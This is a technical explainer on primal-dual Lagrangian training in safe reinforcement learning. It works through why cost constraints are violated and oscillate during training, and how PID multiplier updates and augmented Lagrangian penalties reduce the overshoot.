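# Constraint violation during primal-dual training of safe reinforcement learning agents

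## What does primal-dual training do in a constrained decision problem?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and shifting its behaviour towards actions that earned more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a number that represents harm or wear, and trains the agent to earn reward while keeping that cost below a limit. A popular way to enforce the limit is primal-dual training, which puts a penalty weight on cost and learns the weight together with the agent's behaviour. This training often ends with an agent that respects the limit, but along the way it produces many agents that exceed it, and each of them has to act in its environment to gather data for the next update.

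OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, is a standard example. A robot crosses a cluttered floor with hazardous areas to reach a goal, and a new goal appears once it arrives. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran these tasks in episodes of 1,000 steps, assigned a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe interaction, and limited the expected cost to 25 per episode. The agents they trained on reward alone scored well by taking unsafe actions, because hazards often lie on the way to the goal.

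A simulated robot can drive through a marked circle without breaking anything. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a product in a factory, where a bad movement could damage the arm or the plant, or injure someone working nearby. In that setting the limit matters from the first day of training, and a guarantee about the finished agent does not cover violations that happen while it learns.

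### The constrained problem

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a rule for where the process starts, and the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards over an episode,

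J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A CMDP adds a cost function C and a limit d. The expected cost J_C(π) has the same form as the return, with C in place of R, and the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit. The Safety Gym experiments use undiscounted sums over the episode.

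Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the mathematics of constrained decision problems to chapter 7 of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman, which deals with state-action frequencies, the share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, so a linear programme can find the best policy when the model is finite and known. Altman set out the Lagrangian approach and the dual linear programme in 1998 in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, became the field's standard reference. In it, Altman considers one controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one of them under limits on the others. The contents list includes a worked example on controlling a single-server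 queue, which is a very different problem from controlling a robot near people.

The constraint usually limits only the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. A Safety Gym policy that touches no hazard in 39 of every 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other one inside a hazard has an expected cost of 25, exactly at the limit. For cases where single episodes matter, Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints: a cap on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, or a separate limit for every state.

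A constraint can also mean that the best policy has to choose actions at random. An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but a CMDP may have no best policy of this kind. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example, restated here with its constraint as a limit on cost. The agent starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. On the right it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which offsets cost incurred on the left. On the left it can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The expected cost must not exceed 0. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving earns an expected reward of 1, but the expected cost of 0.5 breaks the limit. Never moving earns 0.25 at an expected cost of −0.25.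 Moving with probability one third brings the expected cost to exactly 0 and earns 0.5, which is more than any fixed choice within the limit earns.

### From a limit to a learned penalty

The simplest way to discourage cost is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from the reward. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving stays profitable. Ray and colleagues add that designers can't work out before training which fine will produce the desired level of safety. A fine that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may stop it from learning anything. In constrained training, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

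The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. It enters an objective called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Primal-dual training seeks a policy π, the primal variable, that maximizes L and a multiplier λ, the dual variable, that minimizes it. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). Finding the policy with the highest minimum over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

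A solution is a saddle point of L, a pair (π\*, λ\*) where changing π alone can't raise L and changing λ alone can't lower it. In the left-right example, λ\* is 1. A move from the left is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying put, so L is 0.5 for every policy, including the one that always moves and breaks the limit. The policy that moves one time in three is the solution because its cost is exactly at the limit, so no change in λ can lower L. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. This is a problem for training, because at λ\* the objective doesn't push the policy towards the mixture of moving and staying that it needs.

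Theorems in this area usually assume Slater's condition: some policy π̄ satisfies every constraint with room to spare, so that J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0. A robot that stands still on clear floor would do. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use the condition to confine the multiplier to a known range. The reason is short. At a saddle point π\* does at least as well on the Lagrangian as π̄, which gives J(π\*) ≥ J(π̄) + λ\*ξ, and hence

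λ\* ≤ (J(π\*) − J(π̄)) / ξ.

If each of H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, λ\* cannot exceed H/ξ. This bound grows as ξ shrinks, so a problem in which even the safest policy barely satisfies the constraint may need a very large penalty.

### One round of training

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and the algorithm has to estimate J and J_C from experience. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the loop, which in its basic form repeats four steps:

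1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the cost over the batch to estimate J_C.
3. Update the multiplier by λ ← (λ + K(J_C − d))₊, where K is a step size and the subscript plus sign turns any negative result into zero.
4. Update the policy to increase J − λJ_C, that is, reward minus λ times cost.

The limit d drops out of the last step because it does not depend on the policy. A policy gradient method uses the sampled episodes to estimate how a small change in θ would alter the objective, then moves θ in the direction that raises it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used variant, clips the objective so that it stops increasing when an update moves action probabilities far from those of the policy that collected the data.

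Practical versions add safeguards. A large λ would make the gradient, and therefore the policy step, very large, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. They also train separate predictors for future reward and future cost, since a single predictor of the combined quantity would go out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

As an invented example, let d = 25, K = 0.01 and λ = 0.50. A batch with an average cost of 40 raises λ to 0.65, so the next policy update weighs cost more heavily. If the following batch averages 15, λ falls to 0.55. The rule adjusts λ based on cost the agent has already incurred, and λ rises only when a batch's average cost exceeds d. If λ starts at zero, the policy trains on reward alone until its measured cost first exceeds d.

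Each batch comes from a different iterate, which is the policy after a given update. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, so each run passed through more than 300 policies. Stooke and colleagues report that these intermediate policies often break the limit and that cost overshoot and oscillation are inherent to the learning dynamics. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta write in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) that Lagrangian methods may eventually converge to the right policy but offer no guarantee for the policies they pass through.

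### Measuring violation

Whether a method "satisfies the constraint" depends on whether one counts only the final policy or also the policies the agent followed during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark comparisons look at the return and cost of the final policy. That is the right test for an agent that learns in a faithful simulator and is deployed afterwards, but it doesn't measure what the agent did while it was learning.

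Ray and colleagues use the cost rate to measure whether training as a whole stayed within the limit on average. It is the total cost accumulated in training divided by the total number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode was within the limit. They count all cost, including cost below the limit, because they hold that equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, though the steady one is clearly preferable.

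A different quantity again is the amount by which policies exceeded the limit, with no credit for the occasions when they stayed under it. Efroni and colleagues put the two ways of counting side by side, and Müller and colleagues call them weak and strong. For the policies π₁, …, π_N of a training run,

weak violation = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong violation = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)₊

In the weak sum, a policy 20 below the limit cancels one 20 above it. The strong sum counts only the amounts above the limit. Both sums use each policy's expected cost, so an unlucky episode under a compliant policy does not change either one. With several constraints, the measure is the largest of the per-constraint sums.

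Take a run of three episodes, each with a new policy, and a limit of 25. If the expected costs are 45, 5 and 25, the differences from the limit are +20, −20 and 0. The weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 20. The final policy complies, and so does the average, yet the first policy had almost twice the permitted cost. Other sequences separate the measures in other ways:

| Expected costs (limit 25) | Final policy complies | Average cost | Weak violation | Strong violation |
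|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 45, 5, 25 | yes | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| 15, 15, 45 | no | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| 60, 40, 20 | yes | 40 | 45 | 50 |

Any upper bound on the strong violation also applies to the weak one, but not vice versa. Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm could alternate forever between unsafe and overly safe policies, and so be unsafe in every second episode, yet have a weak violation of zero. In their example, driving very cautiously in one episode does not repair a vehicle that hit a wall in the previous one. Cancellation is more defensible for quantities that add up over time, such as energy use or gradual wear, because an episode below the limit makes up for one above it. A weak violation of zero or less also guarantees that a mixture policy, which is drawn at random from all the policies in the run, meets the limit in expectation.

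Suppose that the cost estimates are exact and λ starts at zero. As long as the basic multiplier update never has to cut off a negative value, λ equals K times the weak violation so far. If it does cut one off, λ ends up higher than that, so the weak violation is at most λ/K. A bounded multiplier therefore keeps the weak violation bounded as well. To reach the right penalty, however, the run must first exceed the cost limit. With K = 0.01 and a target of λ\* = 1, it must at some stage build up a net excess of 100, for instance through ten batches in a row at a cost of 35. The strong violation cannot be read from λ in the same way. Starting from zero, costs of 45, 5 and 25 take λ up to 0.2 and back to zero, and three batches at exactly the limit of 25 also leave it at zero, even though only the first sequence violates the constraint.

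## Why do the multiplier and the cost oscillate?

A multiplier that reacts only to past cost can cycle even in a problem with one state and two actions. This can happen even if the algorithm knows the reward and cost of its policy exactly.

### A two-action example

The agent makes one choice per episode. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action gives 0 and 0. Let p be the probability that the policy takes the risky action, and let the limit be d = 0.5. Expected reward and expected cost both equal p, so the Lagrangian is

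L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.5).

The best policy within the limit takes the risky action half the time. The saddle point is p = 0.5, λ = 1. At λ = 1 the penalty cancels the reward, so no change in p raises L. At p = 0.5 the cost equals the limit, so no change in λ lowers L.

Suppose first that training is smooth, with p and λ changing continuously. The policy climbs the slope of L, which is 1 − λ, and the multiplier grows in proportion to the excess cost, here at a rate of 16:

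dp/dt = 1 − λ,  dλ/dt = 16(p − 0.5).

A run that starts exactly at the limit with no penalty, at p = 0.5 and λ = 0, then follows

p = 0.5 + 0.25 sin 4t,  λ = 1 − cos 4t.

| Time | p (= expected cost) | λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | p rises above the limit, because λ is below 1 |
| π/8 | 0.75 | 1 | p starts to fall but is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 2 | p drops below the limit, and λ starts to fall from twice its correct value |
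| 3π/8 | 0.25 | 1 | p starts to rise but is still below the limit, so λ keeps falling |
| π/2 | 0.5 | 0 | the cycle repeats |

Over a full cycle, the cost averages exactly 0.5 and the multiplier averages 1, their values at the saddle point. But the policy exceeds the cost limit half the time. The weak violation returns to zero at the end of each cycle, while the strong violation grows by 0.125 every cycle.

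Under these equations, 16(p − 0.5)² + (λ − 1)² stays constant, so instead of converging, the pair (p, λ) moves around a closed ellipse whose size depends only on the starting point. A run that starts with the correct multiplier, λ = 1, but with p = 0.75 follows the same ellipse. So does one that starts at p = 0.5 with λ = 2, although it goes through the safe half of the cycle first. *CSPO* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the initial λ in PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a learned multiplier: a large value often made policies overly cautious, and a small one could lead to long violations or an oscillating cost.

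### Separate updates

Real training moves in steps, and the order of the steps matters. In a simultaneous update, the policy and the multiplier both move on the basis of each other's old values. Write x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 1 for the distances from the saddle point, and give both updates the same step size η:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηyₖ,  yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + ηxₖ.

When both lines are squared and added, the cross terms −2ηxₖyₖ and +2ηxₖyₖ cancel, which leaves

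xₖ₊₁² + yₖ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₖ² + yₖ²).

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η², so the run spirals outwards however small η is, though a smaller η slows it. With η = 0.1, the squared distance doubles about every 70 steps. A run that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 is 0.1 from the saddle point, but after about 320 steps its distance is 0.5, enough for p to swing from 0 to 1. Beyond that distance the formula no longer holds, because p is a probability and can't leave that range.

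Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove this formula for the same pair of equations, which they use to model two neural networks that train against each other. They stress that randomness does not cause the oscillation. Gradient steps are suited to minimising one objective, and they can fail when one variable is updated to decrease a function and the other to increase it.

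Alternating updates, in which λ moves first and the policy update then uses the new λ, behave better. They keep x² + y² + ηxy exactly constant in this example, so the run neither spirals out nor settles. Gidel and colleagues prove that alternating iterates stay bounded without converging, and *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows that they cycle. The four-step training loop described earlier also updates the multiplier before the policy, so a practical run that resembles the example should cycle at a steady width. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) points out that alternating requires no extra measurements, because one measurement of reward and cost serves both updates.

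### When curvature damps the cycle

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained these oscillations by analogy with a moving mass. Let θ be the policy parameters, let a prime mark a rate of change over training time, and let α be the rate of the multiplier. In the terms used here, the smooth updates are

θ′ = ∇J − λ∇J_C,  λ′ = α(J_C − d),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives one equation for the policy alone:

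θ″ + Aθ′ + α(J_C − d)∇J_C = 0,  with A = −∇²J + λ∇²J_C.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. Excess cost stretches the spring, and the damping matrix A, built from the second derivatives of reward and cost, supplies the friction. Platt and Barr add the energy of motion to the energy in the spring,

E = ½|θ′|² + ½α(J_C − d)²,

and show that E changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, meaning that friction is positive in every direction, the energy drains away and a run that stays bounded comes to rest where the constraint holds. The equation treats the constraint as an equality, which fits a cost limit for as long as λ is above zero.

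In the two-action example, reward and cost are linear in p, so A = 0 and the equation reduces to p″ + 16(p − 0.5) = 0, which describes a spring with no friction. A small change to the reward adds friction. If risk has diminishing returns, so that the expected reward is p − ½(p − 0.5)², the saddle point stays where it was, but A becomes 1 and each cycle is less than half as wide as the one before.

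General theorems also link convergence to strict curvature. *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (2019) cites Kose and Uzawa's result that these dynamics converge to a saddle point, if one exists, when the function is strictly convex in the minimising variable and strictly concave in the maximising one. Uzawa required strict curvature only in the primal variable, since a Lagrangian is always linear in λ. *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics* (2017) shows that oscillations can persist without strict curvature.

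Constrained decision problems lack this curvature in their most natural form, because reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted version of Derman's state-action frequencies. A Lagrangian written in those terms therefore has no curvature in any direction. A neural network computes its action probabilities from parameters, which adds curvature, but this curvature need not damp the oscillation. With the usual formula for a choice between two actions, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), A in the example is positive while p moves away from 0.5 and negative while p moves back, and the two effects cancel exactly over a full cycle. Platt and Barr observed undamped oscillation in one of their own tests, which also had a linear objective and required a network to recover a matrix of zeros and ones from a noisy signal.

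### The quarter-cycle lag

In the table above, p peaks at time π/8 and λ peaks at π/4, a quarter of a cycle later. The delay follows from the update rule. The multiplier adds up past excess cost, so it keeps growing until the excess is gone and peaks when no extra penalty is needed. The policy then keeps moving downwards until λ has fallen back to 1.

Stooke and colleagues recorded the same quarter-cycle shift between cost and multiplier when they used deep learning to train a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. Both quantities oscillated throughout training. An integral controller responds only to accumulated error, and Stooke and colleagues recognised the shift as typical of one with poor settings. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, so they added the other two terms of PID control, proportional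 and derivative.

The lag can also make the result too cautious. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier in which each layer could keep at most 30% of its connections. With the basic multiplier update, the layers ended between about 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, because the multipliers had grown too large while the network was still too dense. This overshoot reduced the classifier's accuracy on its training images to 92.0%, compared with 95.1% under an update that reacted sooner. The task did not involve reinforcement learning, so the lag comes from the multiplier rule and does not depend on how an agent explores.

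Oscillation is worse when each state has its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must satisfy a constraint in every state, with a neural network that outputs each state's multiplier. The paper attributes the oscillation to the same delay and adds that the network spreads it between states. When the multiplier overshoots in a dangerous state, it also rises in neighboring safe states.

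### Slow multipliers and long violations

The classical convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove convergence for a scheme in which the estimate of future reward and cost changes fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all. This separation means the proof can treat λ as a constant while the policy adapts to it, so each stage is an ordinary problem with a fixed penalty. Stooke and colleagues note that, with a slow multiplier, the agent may run through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

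If the two-action example restarts from p = 0.5 and λ = 0 with a multiplier rate of 0.01 instead of 16, the policy reaches p = 1 in about half a unit of time and then takes the risky action in every episode. The excess cost is then 0.5, so λ grows by only 0.005 per unit of time, and the policy stays at p = 1 for about 200 units before λ reaches 1 and the cost begins to fall. Afterwards λ stays between 0.95 and 1.05, close to its correct value, while p keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

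With some damping, a slow multiplier can remove the oscillation but increase the total violation. In the version with diminishing returns, a multiplier rate of 0.16 produces no cycle: p rises to 1 and then falls towards 0.5 without dropping below it. A rate of 16 produces a fading oscillation that crosses the limit repeatedly. The total strong violation is 6.25 in the smooth run and about 0.19 in the oscillating one. The 6.25 is 1/0.16, the total excess needed to raise λ from 0 to 1 at the slower rate.

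### What the step size changes

Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate while keeping the policy's fixed, on a task in which the four-legged robot walks to goals under a cost limit of 50. The cost oscillations became smaller and faster, and eventually disappeared. In a small simulation, Müller and colleagues found that a larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. Their algorithm uses one step size for both updates, so the policy sped up along with the multiplier, which may explain the different result.

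The example reproduces both results. If the policy moves at rate a and the multiplier at rate b, then dp/dt = a(1 − λ) and dλ/dt = b(p − 0.5). Starting from the same point as before, p swings by √(a/b) to either side of 0.5, and each cycle takes 2π/√(ab).

| Policy rate a | Multiplier rate b | Range of p | Length of a cycle | Strong violation per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
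| 1 | 64 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Quadrupling only the multiplier's rate halves both the swing and the length of the cycle, in line with the robot experiment. Quadrupling both rates does not change the swing but makes the cycle four times as fast, in line with the simulation. The second result holds beyond this example, because multiplying every rate in a smooth system by the same factor changes only how fast the system moves along its path. In all three rows, the policy is above the limit half the time.

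Making the multiplier as fast as possible, as these formulas suggest, has drawbacks. With simultaneous updates and unequal step sizes a and b, the growth factor is 1 + ab instead of 1 + η², so a faster multiplier also drives the run outwards faster. Platt and Barr describe a related effect in systems with friction. As the constant multiplying the constraint grows, a run that used to settle smoothly starts to oscillate, and past some point it takes longer to converge. Stooke and colleagues found that the robot's final reward fell when the multiplier's rate was very high. The example does not reproduce that loss, since its average reward is 0.5 at every setting in the table.

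The effect of a given rate also depends on the task. If the risky action earned 10 instead of 1, the correct multiplier would be 10, and at the same rate λ would need ten times as much accumulated excess cost to reach it. Stooke and colleagues found in experiments that multiplying all rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the multiplier's settings by ten. The balance between reward and cost can shift even within a single run as the agent improves, so a rate that works early may be too slow later.

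### Noisy costs and partly trained policies

The analysis so far assumed that the algorithm uses the exact expected cost. In practice it averages the cost over a batch of episodes, and the noise in this estimate can start an oscillation by itself. At p = 0.5, the average cost of 25 episodes has a standard error of 0.1. The multiplier adds up these errors along with the real excess, and without friction nothing removes them. If a run starts exactly at the saddle point, alternates its updates with a step size of 0.1, and estimates the cost from 25 episodes each time, its typical distance from the saddle point is about 0.1 after 100 updates and close to 0.2 after 400.

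A fast multiplier amplifies the noise. When Stooke and colleagues set its rate to 0.1 on the button task, the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. They attribute the loss of reward to these jumps, because a steadier penalty let the agent keep learning about reward at every update.

Larger batches reduce the noise but make the information older. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this trade-off for soft actor-critic, an algorithm that normally updates its policy after every step in the environment. Estimating the cost from the newest step alone is very noisy, and freezing the policy until a full batch is collected wastes experience. Frequent multiplier updates on a large store of samples, many of them from earlier policies, caused significant overshoot. Old data does this because the delay acts as negative friction.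 In the example, if the multiplier responds to the cost as it was 0.05 time units earlier, about a thirtieth of a cycle, each cycle is nearly twice as wide as the last until p or λ reaches the end of its range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, likewise attribute the lag and overshoot to abrupt changes in the cost after each policy update and to randomness in the cost estimates.

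Stooke and colleagues point out that λ may drift away from its optimal value even if it starts there, because each iteration only partially optimises the policy. In the example, if a run starts at λ = 1 with p = 0.75, λ immediately climbs to 2. More policy training between multiplier updates would not fix this. A fully trained policy always takes the risky action when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1, so the cost would jump between 0 and 1 each time λ crossed its optimal value.

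## Can a better multiplier update stop the overshoot?

The basic multiplier rule has one setting, its step size, and no value works well throughout training because a small step size allows long violations and a large one amplifies noise. Stooke and colleagues therefore changed the form of the rule by treating training as a system under feedback control. The policy's cost is the measurement, the limit d is the target, and λ is the control input. Any rule that computes a non-negative λ from the history of costs is a candidate.

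The basic rule is integral control, because λ follows the accumulated excess cost. The order of the violations doesn't affect this sum. λ ends up 20K higher whether two batches exceed the limit by 20 and then 0, or by 0 and then 20, even though the policy has just returned to the limit in the first case and has just broken it in the second.

### The PID rule

PID control adds a response to the current error and another to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues give each of the three terms its own gain, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. After every batch the rule runs these lines:

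1. Measure the cost J_C of the current policy.
2. Δ ← J_C − d. This is the current error, which is positive when the policy exceeds the limit.
3. ∂ ← (J_C − J_prev)₊. This is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, and a fall counts as zero.
4. I ← (I + Δ)₊. This is the running sum of errors, which cannot go below zero.
5. λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊. This is the new multiplier.
6. J_prev ← J_C. This stores the cost for the next round.

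Both I and J_prev start at zero. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the basic rule remains.

In the invented example from the first section, the limit was 25, λ started at 0.50, and two batches with average costs of 40 and 15 moved it to 0.65 and then 0.55. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02, K_D = 0.01, I = 50 and a previous cost of 25, λ again starts at 0.50. The batch at 40 then gives λ = 0.30 + 0.65 + 0.15 = 1.10, and the batch at 15 gives λ = −0.20 + 0.55 + 0 = 0.35. The penalty now jumps as soon as the cost does, and drops as soon as the cost is back within the limit.

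The proportional term also lets λ fall before the policy has met the limit. Between batches, this term changes λ by K_P times the change in the error, so it pushes λ down whenever the excess shrinks. Sohrabi and colleagues contrast this with momentum, a common way to speed up gradient methods by repeating part of the previous step. Momentum can keep raising λ after the constraint is met, which makes overshoot more likely.

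The derivative term responds to rising cost even while the policy is within the limit. It is one-sided so that it resists increases in cost without hindering decreases. In the example, a two-sided version would have subtracted another 0.25 after the second batch, leaving λ at 0.10 just because the cost had fallen quickly.

The integral term is still necessary. When the cost remains at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the accumulated sum can keep λ at the value required to hold the cost there.

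A responsive λ can become large very suddenly, which makes the division of the policy objective by 1 + λ more important. Writing u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows the gradient

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C.

The weights always add up to 1. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9, cost has 90% of the weight. Stooke and colleagues also applied the rescaling to the basic method in their comparisons, so the rescaling cannot explain the differences they found.

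### The two-action example under PID control

In the two-action example, the undamped cycle took p, the probability of the risky action, from 0.25 to 0.75. With a proportional term and the same integral rate of 16, the equation for p becomes

p″ + K_P p′ + 16(p − 0.5) = 0.

The proportional gain is the friction that the example lacked. At K_P = 8 the system is critically damped, meaning that this is the smallest gain at which p returns to the limit without crossing it. From the same start, p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the run follows

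p = 0.5 + t e^(−4t).

The cost peaks once, at about 0.59, and then settles at 0.5. The multiplier reaches 1.14 at most, where it used to reach 2.

A derivative gain acts like extra mass, because it changes the first term of the equation to (1 + K_D)p″. With K_P = 8 and K_D = 1, the cost rises half as fast at first and peaks at about 0.58. Friction does not increase with the mass, so with a two-sided derivative p dips slightly below the limit before it settles. The one-sided version switches off at the peak and avoids the dip.

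| K_P | K_D | Peak cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Total strong violation | Time until p stays within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | grows by 0.125 per cycle | never |
| 8 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1, two-sided | 0.58 | 0.497 | 0.065 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1, one-sided | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 2.0 |

The total violation hardly changes between the damped rows because the integral term alone must supply λ = 1 at the end of each run. At a rate of 16, this requires an accumulated excess of 1/16, or 0.0625. A stronger proportional term only spreads this excess over a longer time at a lower level. Similarly, any PID run that starts with I = 0 and settles at the limit must accumulate a net excess of λ\*/K_I. With K_I = 0.001 and λ\* = 1, that is 1,000 units of cost summed over updates. PID control can stop the violations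 caused by cycling, but it does not remove the first violation.

For policies with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds K_P ∇J_C ∇J_Cᵀ to the damping matrix A. This addition is positive semidefinite and increases damping along the direction in which the cost changes. They find that the derivative term weakens the existing damping, and they warn that it may be prone to instability.

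Noise and delay limit how large the gains can be. With the batches of 25 episodes used earlier, a proportional gain of 8 turns the standard error of 0.1 in the cost into an error of 0.8 in λ. If the measured cost is also 0.05 time units old, as in the earlier example of delay, a proportional gain above about 31 makes the run diverge until p or λ reaches the end of its range. Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. Stooke and colleagues kept 95% of the previous smoothed proportional signal at each update, so the measurements in it were on average about 19 updates old. They also smoothed the derivative and computed it across 15 updates.

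### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks. Two of the tasks used Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The cost limits were 25 for a point robot moving to goals, 50 for a car pressing buttons, 50 for Doggo walking to goals, and 200 for Doggo pressing buttons. They varied K_I from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs at each setting.

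They compared final return with the strong violation summed over training. Proportional control reduced the violation on all four tasks for values of K_I below 10⁻¹. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On the goal task with Doggo, where a very fast basic multiplier had lowered the return, the proportional term eased the trade-off between return and violation. Most oscillation shrank to the level of the measurement noise once K_I exceeded 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high up to 10⁻¹. Some of these settings achieved a combination of high return and low violation that no setting of the basic rule matched.

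The evidence covers a wide range of K_I, so a single badly chosen baseline is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, each setting had only a few runs, and the team set the controller gains by hand. The violation score is also biased upward because it uses noisy batch averages. Even when a policy complies, some batches exceed the limit by chance and raise the score, while batches below the limit don't lower it, so even a perfect controller would score above zero.

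The derivative term was tested more narrowly. In the task where Doggo pressed buttons, adding the term removed the overshoot from both the basic rule and the version with a proportional term. In two further tasks, the team raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With derivative control, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. A gradual climb is useful when people monitoring the system need time to intervene.

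Stooke and colleagues also reduced the need to retune when the reward scale changes. Scaling the rewards changes the multiplier that a task needs, so they rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which gives the two equal influence at λ = 1. Runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 then followed nearly identical paths under the same gains.

### The quadratic penalty

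A much older remedy changes the training objective and leaves the multiplier update alone. The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty on violations. For a cost limit it is

L_c(π, λ) = J(π) − [(λ + c(J_C(π) − d))₊² − λ²] / 2c,

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Near or above the limit, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (c/2)(J_C − d)². Once the cost is below the limit by λ/c or more, the penalty stops affecting the policy, so it does not push an already safe policy to become even safer.

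The policy gradient explains the damping:

∇J − (λ + c(J_C − d))₊ ∇J_C.

The policy trains as if the multiplier were λ + c(J_C − d), where λ is the accumulated part and c(J_C − d) is proportional to the current excess. With c = 8, the two-action example follows the same path as under a proportional gain of 8. The penalty also adds the curvature that the example lacked, making L_c concave in p, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian is linear.

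Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove the connection in general. For equality constraints, proportional-integral control and gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of policies. For inequality constraints, such as a cost limit, the two methods converge to the same set of points. These results undercut one advantage Stooke and colleagues claimed for their rule. They noted that the quadratic penalty adds a second-derivative term to the damping matrix, which could weaken the damping. But their matrix contains the same term, because their λ already includes the proportional part.

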